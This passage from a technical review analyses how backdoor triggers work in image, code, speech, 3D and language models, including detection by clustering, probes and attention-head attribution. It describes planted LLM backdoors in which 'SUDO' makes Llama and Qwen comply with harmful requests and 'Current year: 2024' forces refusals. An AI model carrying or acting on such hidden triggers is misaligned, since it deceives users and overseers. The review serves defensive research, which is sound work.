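Strength in this sense compares the outputs of networks trained on different data. The trigger displacement compares one image with and without the trigger inside a single network, so it can be large even when the strength is zero. Suppose an image of a dog with the trigger patch has a margin of 10 for "bird" whether the network was trained on 1,250 or 1,251 poisoned inputs. The strength at that point is zero. But if the same image without the patch has a margin of −5 in both networks, the patch shifts the margin by 15 in each.

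The strong-signal explanation concerns the shift of 15. The closest quantity in the training experiments is the level of g(k), which shows how confident the network has become about triggered images. A steep slope in g(k) means only that the network learns the association from few examples, which fits both explanations. The detector's success therefore does not favour the strong-signal explanation, even though the detector's assumption refers to the "strongest" feature.

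### Triggers in models that nobody attacked

In *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2024) looked for triggers in 54 normally trained models (40 image classifiers and 14 language models). They took trigger forms from known attacks, such as patches and blended pictures, and searched for a pattern of each form that would make the model assign most inputs to a chosen class. For most forms, the search on a CIFAR-10 model used 100 images. A pattern counted only if it was no larger than the trigger in the corresponding attack. They found 315 of these inherent backdoors, with at least one in every model.

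A patch covering 0.9% of the image caused one ImageNet model to classify 93.8% of the 50,000 validation images as the target class. Across 20 CIFAR-10 models, the average success rate was 88% for patches and 86% for blended patterns, but only 32% for warping. The composite form, which replaces half of the image, had a 99.95% success rate. This is little evidence of hidden weaknesses, because a model has good reason to classify an image as an aeroplane when it contains half of one.

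The training data seem to be the main source of these triggers. Tao and colleagues trained three models on different random selections of 80% of the data. The patches they found for one class pair were mostly blue in all three models, and a patch from one model worked on 81% to 96% of images when tested on the other two. The network also mattered. A patch found on a vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of pieces, contained recognisable features of the target class and worked on 72% of images when tested on a ResNet-50. Patches found on the ResNet-50 looked random and rarely worked on the transformer. An effective trigger in an unattacked model can therefore contain recognisable features of the target class or be a pattern that means nothing to a person.

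These networks never trained on mislabelled inputs containing the trigger, so a pattern can evidently override the content of most images without the network having learned a rule for it from poisoned data. However, the search for such patterns tries many of them on a trained model and keeps the most effective. It can show which patterns the model is sensitive to, but it can't identify the training images that caused the sensitivity.

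*Securing Code Understanding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar search on language models for program code. The triggers are variable or function names, and the main experiment covers 44 combinations of model, task and target. The strongest results came from defect detection, where the model decides whether a piece of code has a flaw. Renaming a variable changed the answer to "not defective" for 73.8% of defective samples with UniXcoder and 57.2% with CodeBERT. CodeBERT classified only 61.3% of ordinary samples correctly on this two-way task, so its answers may have been easy to change.

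Elsewhere the triggers were weak. Six of the combinations concern code search and use a different measure. Of the other 38, only three had a success rate above 25%, and in code repair no trigger exceeded 9.1%. The study's claim that natural backdoors are prevalent therefore holds only for weak effects.

Chen and colleagues traced some of the effect to words that occur unusually often with the target in the training data. One trigger for promoting code in searches containing "file" was the name "align_FN_loads_sam_filename". Code with the full name appeared on average 31% of the way down the results. Removing "filename" moved it to 41%, while removing other parts generally had less effect. But the five words most biased toward the target worked only slightly better as triggers than random words, so the correlation in the data does not explain the whole effect.

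It is also debatable whether "filename" is a backdoor, because code that handles a filename probably does concern files. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary is unclear. In defect detection, they would not count a function such as "strcpy" as a backdoor even though it is highly predictive, because it is directly connected with unsafe memory operations. On their account, the problem is that the model relies too heavily on a feature, so a natural backdoor differs from a legitimate feature in degree.

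### Whether natural triggers form separate clusters

If natural triggers succeeded as often as planted ones but produced no separate cluster, success alone could not cause the cluster. Both studies provide some relevant evidence, but neither makes exactly this comparison.

Tao and colleagues applied Activation Clustering to their ImageNet models and calculated the silhouette score of each resulting split. Sets that contained triggered images scored no higher than sets of clean images alone, and many clean sets had high scores. Qi and colleagues, by contrast, supplied the true groups for their measurements. Activation Clustering may have split the images by some other property, such as background, and missed a real gap between triggered and clean ones.

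Chen and colleagues compared a backdoored CodeBERT with a normally trained one, using 1,000 code samples. In t-SNE plots, samples with a planted trigger formed clear clusters in the deeper layers, while samples with a natural trigger stayed mixed with clean code. Chen and colleagues also measured how far each kind of trigger moved a sample's representation on average, using distances in the original space rather than the plot.

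| Layer | Planted trigger | Natural trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| 7 | 1.08 | 1.80 |
| 8 | 6.66 | 1.94 |
| 12 | 7.82 | 2.82 |

The planted trigger's displacement starts smaller than the natural trigger's and ends almost three times as large. It jumps between layers 7 and 8, as it would if training on poisoned data had taught the deeper layers to respond to the trigger and amplify its effect. The model had no such training on the natural trigger, whose displacement grows slowly.

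The comparison does not isolate the cause of the clusters, because the planted triggers succeeded on nearly all samples and the natural ones on far fewer. Samples whose classification did not change would probably stay among the clean ones. The distances also come from two different networks, whose representations may have different scales. Poisoned training could produce a larger displacement whether the model learned a strong trigger signal or a separate shortcut rule.

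Neither study measured how well known groups separate for natural and planted triggers with equal success rates in the same network. The bow-tied cats suggest a more direct experiment, in which a researcher could choose a rare natural accessory that occurs in only one class and plant an artificial pattern in equally many images of that class. If both groups separated equally well at the same margin, the planted pattern's separation would need no special explanation.

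### Who decides which features are semantic

In the strong-signal explanation, the trigger overrides all semantic features, but the explanation doesn't require them to be semantic. Overshoot depends only on the trigger's shift and the source class's lead without the trigger, whether that lead came from ears, grass or camera noise. Strength, as *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* defines it, doesn't require judging a feature's meaning either.

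An experimenter can also test part of the separate-rule explanation without deciding which parts of an image are semantic, by checking whether the class scores of triggered images depend on the rest of the image. The further claim that the network learns the trigger independently of semantic features requires a list of those features. If the list contains whatever the trained network uses, it includes the trigger as soon as the backdoor works, and the claim is false by definition. Tao and colleagues rely on human judgement instead. Their definition of a backdoor requires that the trigger not change how a person would classify the input. In practice, they replace the person's judgement with a limit on the trigger's size, and this limit allowed half an aeroplane to count as a trigger.

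A set of trusted clean examples can also supply the list. *EX-RAY* (2021) uses one to tell planted triggers from natural features. It finds the internal feature maps that distinguish clean images of the source class from clean images of the target class, and those that distinguish source-class images with and without the trigger. It calls a trigger natural if the two sets overlap enough:

size of the overlap > β × size of the smaller set

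If one set has ten feature maps, the other has eight, and they share six, the overlap is 75% of the smaller set. The trigger then counts as natural if the threshold β is below 0.75. The method also swaps the feature maps between images to check that each set can change the model's answer in the other set's comparison.

For the same network with the same clusters, the result depends on which examples the user trusts. If the trusted examples include enough cats with bow ties, the bow tie can count as an ordinary feature of cats, and a network that uses it is doing the main task. If the user leaves those pictures out, the bow tie can count as a trigger that the network learned separately.

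## The same question in language, speech and 3D models

Many backdoors outside image classification have no target class. An attacker can make a language model write a fixed sentence, comply with a request it should refuse, or answer questions wrongly. With no such class, researchers usually compare triggered inputs with clean ones. That comparison cannot show latent separation in the earlier sense, because a model's representation of a dog image with a trigger patch can differ clearly from those of ordinary dog images and still lie among those of real bird images, the target class.

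### Attention heads in language models

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a vector for each one, its hidden state. Each layer adds two terms to it:

h(i) = h(i − 1) + a(i) + m(i)

Here a(i) is the total output of the layer's attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and m(i) is the output of the MLP, a small network that processes each token on its own. The hidden state of the last token determines the next word.

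*Backdoor Attribution* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) planted three backdoors in Llama-2-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B, two language models with about seven billion weights each. It fine-tuned them on 1,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. In the first backdoor, lines of verse around a news article make the model label sports news as world news. In the second, the phrase "Current year: 2024" makes it answer any request with a fixed refusal. In the third, the word "SUDO" makes it comply with harmful requests.

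To find the heads involved, they averaged each head's output over triggered inputs, put that average into the model while it processed clean inputs, and measured how much more likely the attacker's output became. They then removed the 32 most influential heads, about 3% of the total. In a separate test, they summed these heads' average outputs into a "backdoor vector" and added it to or subtracted it from the hidden state at one layer. The table gives the attack success rates, with the vector applied at the layer where it worked best.

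| Model | Backdoor | With trigger | Trigger, 32 heads removed | Trigger, vector subtracted | No trigger, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | wrong news label | 100% | 9.7% | 1.6% | 48.4% |
| Llama | fixed refusal | 100% | 69.5% | 4.7% | 66.0% |
| Llama | harmful compliance | 75.8% | 3.5% | 0.4% | 85.2% |
| Qwen | wrong news label | 91.9% | 30.7% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Qwen | fixed refusal | 100% | 90.6% | 25.0% | 48.1% |
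| Qwen | harmful compliance | 78.9% | 54.3% | 55.9% | 26.6% |

The paper's abstract and its 2026 conference version, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, both claim that removing about 3% of the heads reduces the success rate by over 90%. The table supports this for only two of the six combinations. For the fixed refusal in Llama, subtracting the vector nearly stopped the backdoor, but removing the heads that supplied the vector left a success rate of 69.5%, so the trigger can evidently also affect the output through other parts of the network. Vectors built from random heads had little effect, raising the success rate to at most 6.7% and lowering it by at most about 10 points.

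A small number of influential heads shows where the trigger's information passes through the network, but not how later layers combine it with the content, so it doesn't imply a separate rule. In the earlier toy model's notation, one network could compute D = u + 10v, which adds the trigger to the content, and another could compute D = (1 − v)u + 5v, which ignores the content when v is 1. Raising v from 0 to 1 makes both networks classify dogs with u = −2, −3 and −4 as birds, but D becomes 8, 7 and 6 in the first network and 5 for every dog in the second. The published success rates don't show which pattern the language models follow.

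The harmful-compliance backdoor shows this limit well. A fixed refusal doesn't require the model to read the request, but a useful answer to a harmful request does. In Llama, the vector controls both backdoors, so control by a single vector cannot be evidence that the model ignores content. (The measure of compliance is crude, because any answer without a refusal phrase counts, including nonsense. Subtracting the vector is the more convincing test here, because success falls to 0.4% only if the model refuses again.)

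The vector had almost no effect after layer 27. If it simply raised the scores of the attacker's words, it should still work near the output, so later layers must first convert it into something else. This counts against the simplest version of the strong-signal explanation but does not establish a separate rule. The vector is the heads' average output on triggered inputs rather than a trigger displacement, which would be the difference between their outputs on triggered and clean inputs, so subtracting it also removes some of their normal contribution.

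Yu and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers that receive a hidden state and predict whether the input contained the trigger. The probes were 90% to 100% accurate from the first layer onwards. Probes trained on one layer in the deeper half of the network also worked well on the other layers in that half, so the trigger's representation seems to become stable there. But high probe accuracy alone favours neither explanation, because even an unpoisoned model represents a text containing "SUDO" differently from one without it. Training the same probes on an unpoisoned model would be a useful control.

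### Attention to the trigger and to the content

*Apple of Sodom* (2022) examined attention in a backdoored sentence encoder, a model that converts a sentence into one vector. In its example sentence, "I love the cf music", where "cf" is the trigger, the token that summarises the sentence attended strongly to "cf" in the last four layers, which it never did in a clean model.

A head's attention weights add up to 1, so more attention to the trigger means less to the other words. Suppose four words have weights of 0.25 each. If a trigger is added and gets a weight of 0.8, each word is left with 0.05, and the head passes on a fifth as much of their content. Within that head, a stronger trigger signal and a loss of content are the same change, so the two explanations are hard to separate at this level. The hidden state as a whole can still keep the content, because each layer adds to what earlier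 layers stored.

### Models that match images with text

CLIP converts images and captions into vectors and matches those that point in similar directions. *A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) splits each image's vector into a sum of contributions from parts of the image, attention heads and MLPs. Triggers confined to a small patch mainly affected attention heads, especially in the last layer. Triggers spread over the whole image mainly affected MLPs in several late layers, possibly because a head can attend to one patch but has no particular place to attend to when a faint pattern covers the whole image.

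Some heads in the last layer still represented their usual properties, such as colour or location, when the trigger was present. Because the image's vector is a sum that includes these heads' outputs, they still add content to it. This is more consistent with a trigger signal added to the content than with a rule that maps all triggered inputs to one point. The evidence would be stronger if the remaining content also changed how confidently CLIP chose the attacker's answer.

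*Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) compared a CLIP classifier fine-tuned on clean CIFAR-10 images with one fine-tuned on images poisoned by BadNet, and described in words the concepts each attention head had picked up. The trigger hardly changed these concepts in the clean classifier but shifted them in the backdoored one, so the shift results from training on poisoned data and not merely from the presence of a visible patch. However, a strong added signal could change a head's most prominent concept without erasing the old one, so the result fits both explanations.

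In CLIP, the text vectors take the place of the last layer's weights, and some attacks change them too. *BadCLIP* (2023) trains a component that adapts the text prompt to each image, so the trigger changes both the image vector f and the target class's text vector g. The score f · g then changes by

δf · g + f · δg + δf · δg

where δf and δg are the two displacements. Triggered images still formed separable features in *BadCLIP*, but an analysis of image vectors alone would miss the last two terms. The text side matters in practice, because a version whose prompts did not respond to the trigger failed on classes that were absent from training. A small displacement of the image therefore doesn't imply a weak signal in such a model. The attack itself favours neither explanation.

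### Linear detection in models that reason without words

Some language models reason through a series of hidden states instead of writing out the steps. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (Parekh, 2026) planted backdoors in such models by optimising the trigger's input vector together with the model's weights. A linear probe distinguished triggered from clean hidden states with an AUC of 1.0, which means every triggered state scored higher than every clean one. This way of planting a backdoor gives the attacker more control than data poisoning does, so the results may not carry over to poisoned models.

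Perfect linear detection doesn't require a strong signal or a separate cluster. Suppose the states have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, and the trigger shifts them by 1 in the second. The shift is 10 standard deviations in that direction, so a probe detects it almost perfectly. But two triggered states are typically about 11 apart, roughly the same distance as between a triggered state and a clean one, so the silhouette score would be only about 0.01.

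In one partly trained model with 124 million weights, all 200 triggered inputs had altered hidden states, but the model still answered 74 correctly, so the attack success rate was 63%. A state counted as altered if the cosine between its displacement and the direction of the wrong answer was above 0.3. One interpretation is that the trigger shifted every state, but in 74 cases not far enough to override the content. The strong-signal explanation would predict this for a signal that is still too weak.

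The task makes that interpretation less certain. The questions had true-or-false answers, and the attacker trained the model to reverse them. If half the correct answers are "true", a model that always answers "true" gives the reversed answer half the time. A success rate of 63% is above that level, but the model may still have answered many questions without using their content. The model has to use the question to reverse answers reliably, just as an all-to-all image backdoor has to use the true class. The result on the partly trained model does not clearly favour either explanation.

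Parekh also presents a proposition as a guarantee that any successful backdoor leaves a linearly detectable signature. It assumes a linear last layer and a model that gives some attacker-chosen answers on triggered inputs and some correct answers on clean ones. If w(wrong) and w(right) are the last layer's weights for the two answers, the proposition says that the direction

v = w(wrong) − w(right)

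separates at least one triggered final state from at least one clean one. Ignoring constants, this follows directly from the scores. A triggered state that produces the wrong answer has a positive product with v, and a clean state that produces the right answer has a negative one.

This guarantee is much weaker than detection of all triggered inputs. The same calculation separates a clean dog from a clean bird, so it isn't specific to backdoors. It also doesn't separate triggered inputs from clean inputs with the same answer, which latent separation requires. If the trigger reverses true-or-false answers, a triggered input and a clean input that both lead to "false" lie on the same side of v. The probe's perfect score must therefore depend on a different direction. That score was measured on particular models and does not follow from the proposition.

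### A typewriter click in speech models

Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025), in *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, studied a model that transcribes recordings and reports the speaker's gender, age and emotion. An audio encoder converts the recording into vectors, and a connector converts these into inputs for a language model, which writes the answer. The trigger was a 220-millisecond typewriter click at a random point in the recording, though for transcription the click had to repeat throughout. In separate experiments, the trigger made the model output a fixed sentence as the transcription, "female" as the gender, 25 as the age or "angry" as the emotion.

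With the standard encoder, the attacks succeeded on 94% to 99% of triggered recordings. Fortier and colleagues then compared the poisoned encoder's output for 100 recordings with and without the click. The cosine similarity was 0.62 for the transcription attack and between 0.77 and 0.87 for the others. In a clean model, the two versions were almost identical. If the vectors have equal lengths, the length of the displacement relative to the vector is

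√(2 − 2 × cosine)

which gives 0.87 for transcription and 0.51 to 0.68 for the other tasks. The click therefore moved the representation considerably. The poisoned recordings nevertheless formed no apparent cluster in a plot of the age attack. For this attack, the comparison group consisted of speakers aged 18 to 32, since an age prediction has no target class.

One reason is that recordings already differ in many other ways, so poisoned and clean recordings can be far apart without forming the two main clusters. The usual clustering method, k-means, favours the split that explains the most variance. If men and women are equally common and a distance G apart, a split by gender explains 0.25G², by the covariance formula given earlier for spectral signatures. If 10% of the recordings are poisoned and lie at a distance Δ from the rest, a split by poison explains only 0.09Δ², so k-means favours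 it only when Δ exceeds 1.67G.

The clustering results match this account. In all four attacks, splitting the recordings into two clusters failed to isolate the poisoned ones and mostly divided the speakers by gender. With four clusters, one contained the poisoned recordings in every attack. This suggests that the poison is not the largest difference between recordings, which is a narrower conclusion than Fortier and colleagues' claim that poisoned recordings are not directly separable. However, a defender would not know in advance to use four clusters.

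The gender attack, whose poisoned recordings were male voices labelled "female", was the exception to the division by gender. The click may have moved these voices towards female ones. But the small share of male voices may be enough to explain the exception. If men and women are equally common and the attacker poisons 7.5% of the men, male voices make up only about 7% of the recordings labelled "female", and gender explains about a quarter as much variance as in a balanced group.

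The lack of a cluster in the age attack is evidence that the encoder does not map all triggered recordings to one point, since they would then form a tight spot in the plot. Training also favors keeping the recording's content, because the model must still report the properties that are not under attack. An image classifier with a single task has no such requirement. The language model could still ignore the speaker's real age at a later stage.

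Fortier and colleagues also trained each component separately on poisoned data while keeping the other two frozen in a clean state.

| Component trained on poisoned data | Transcription attack | Emotion attack |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 99.2% | 93.7% |
| Audio encoder only | 95.9% | 90.1% |
| Connector only | 59.0% | 85.3% |
| Language model only | 0.0% | 57.1% |

The last two rows test whether a backdoor needs a large shift in the encoder's output. The clean encoder responded little to the click, but training only the connector on poisoned data produced an emotion backdoor with a success rate of 85.3%. This resembles the toy model's case of a small shift with a large weight. However, the average difference could understate the click's effect if the encoder's output changes a lot for only a fraction of a second.

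In another experiment, they kept the poisoned encoder and trained the other two components on clean data. The attacks on transcription, gender and age failed, and the connector's outputs for triggered and clean recordings became almost identical again. The encoder had probably kept the information for these tasks despite the large displacement, because a connector cannot restore words that the encoder has erased. This favours a trigger signal added to the content over a rule that replaces it. However, the outputs for two unrelated recordings might also be similar, so knowing that similarity would make the comparison more conclusive.

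The emotion attack still succeeded on 63.5% of recordings. When Fortier and colleagues reused the poisoned connector or language model instead, the rates were 19% and 17% respectively, about what guessing among six emotions would give. They suggest that the attack survives because one recording can plausibly express several emotions. The result also suggests that the click's displacement resembles the encoder's ordinary signs of anger, since components trained only on clean data treated it as anger. The trigger rule may therefore not be independent of the main task in emotion recognition.

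### Source shapes in 3D autoencoders

An autoencoder has an encoder that compresses an input into a short vector, its code, and a decoder that reconstructs the input from that code. In *Information Blackhole*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) backdoored autoencoders for 3D shapes, which they represented as clouds of 2,048 points. In the main experiments, 10% of the training shapes carried a trigger, and the autoencoder was trained to output a fixed target shape for them, such as a computer monitor. Producing that target doesn't require the triggered input's true shape, so an encoder that learned a separate rule could give every triggered input the same code.

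The table shows the Chamfer distance, in thousandths, between the outputs for triggered inputs and the target after ordinary training on this mixture. Chamfer distance depends on how far the points of one shape are from the nearest points of the other. Lower values mean a more successful attack. For comparison, the error on clean shapes was between 4.2 and 5.9.

| Data set | Small ball added | Shape slightly deformed | Shape altered by another autoencoder |
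|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet10 | 1.5 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| ModelNet40 | 1.1 | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| ShapeNetPart | 1.6 | 22.1 | 4.7 |

In t-SNE plots for ModelNet40, shapes with the added ball were clearly separate from clean ones but still formed smaller groups by source class. Deformed shapes lay inside or near the clean region. A ball adds the same unfamiliar feature to every shape, whereas a slight deformation resembles the natural variation between shapes, so it may shift codes in directions in which clean codes already vary. The deformation was also the least successful trigger on all three data sets.

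The codes still grouped by source class, so they kept some of the original content even when the ball worked well. To measure this without relying on a plot, Yang and colleagues averaged the codes in each class and calculated the distance between every pair of averages, once for clean inputs and once for triggered ones. They then calculated the rank correlation between the two lists of distances. If the trigger shifts every code by the same displacement, the distances don't change and the correlation is 1. But the correlation is also 1 if distances of 2, 5 and 6 shrink to 0.02, 0.05 and 0.06, so it measures how well the relative arrangement of the classes is preserved, not how much content remains.

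Some outputs also depended on the remaining content. In one example, as Yang and colleagues strengthened the deformation, the output changed gradually from the original shape to the target. They interpret this as competition between the trigger and the source shape, which is close to the strong-signal explanation. But a stronger deformation also removes more of the source shape, so the output could change without a stronger trigger signal. A gradual change would also be consistent with a separate rule.

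An intervention gives better evidence of competition. Penalizing differences between source classes in the triggered codes during training brought the outputs closer to the target in all nine combinations in the table. In the hardest case, the deformation attack on ShapeNetPart, the distance fell from 22.1 to 13.8. Without the penalty, the source content had apparently interfered with the backdoor. The penalty may also have helped in other ways, because on ModelNet10 it improved the deformation attack but barely changed how the classes were arranged.

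The paper's mathematical results on information are weaker evidence, because they start from the assumption that a triggered code is a sum:

code = target code + source-class offset + noise

Yang and colleagues prove that removing the offset leaves more information about the target and less about the source. Their theorem assumes that the network adds the trigger's effect to the content. The evidence for this assumption comes from the measured codes and outputs, which favour the strong-signal explanation over one in which all triggered inputs map to a common point. An autoencoder is unusually likely to keep content, because 90% of its training examples require it to reproduce the input.
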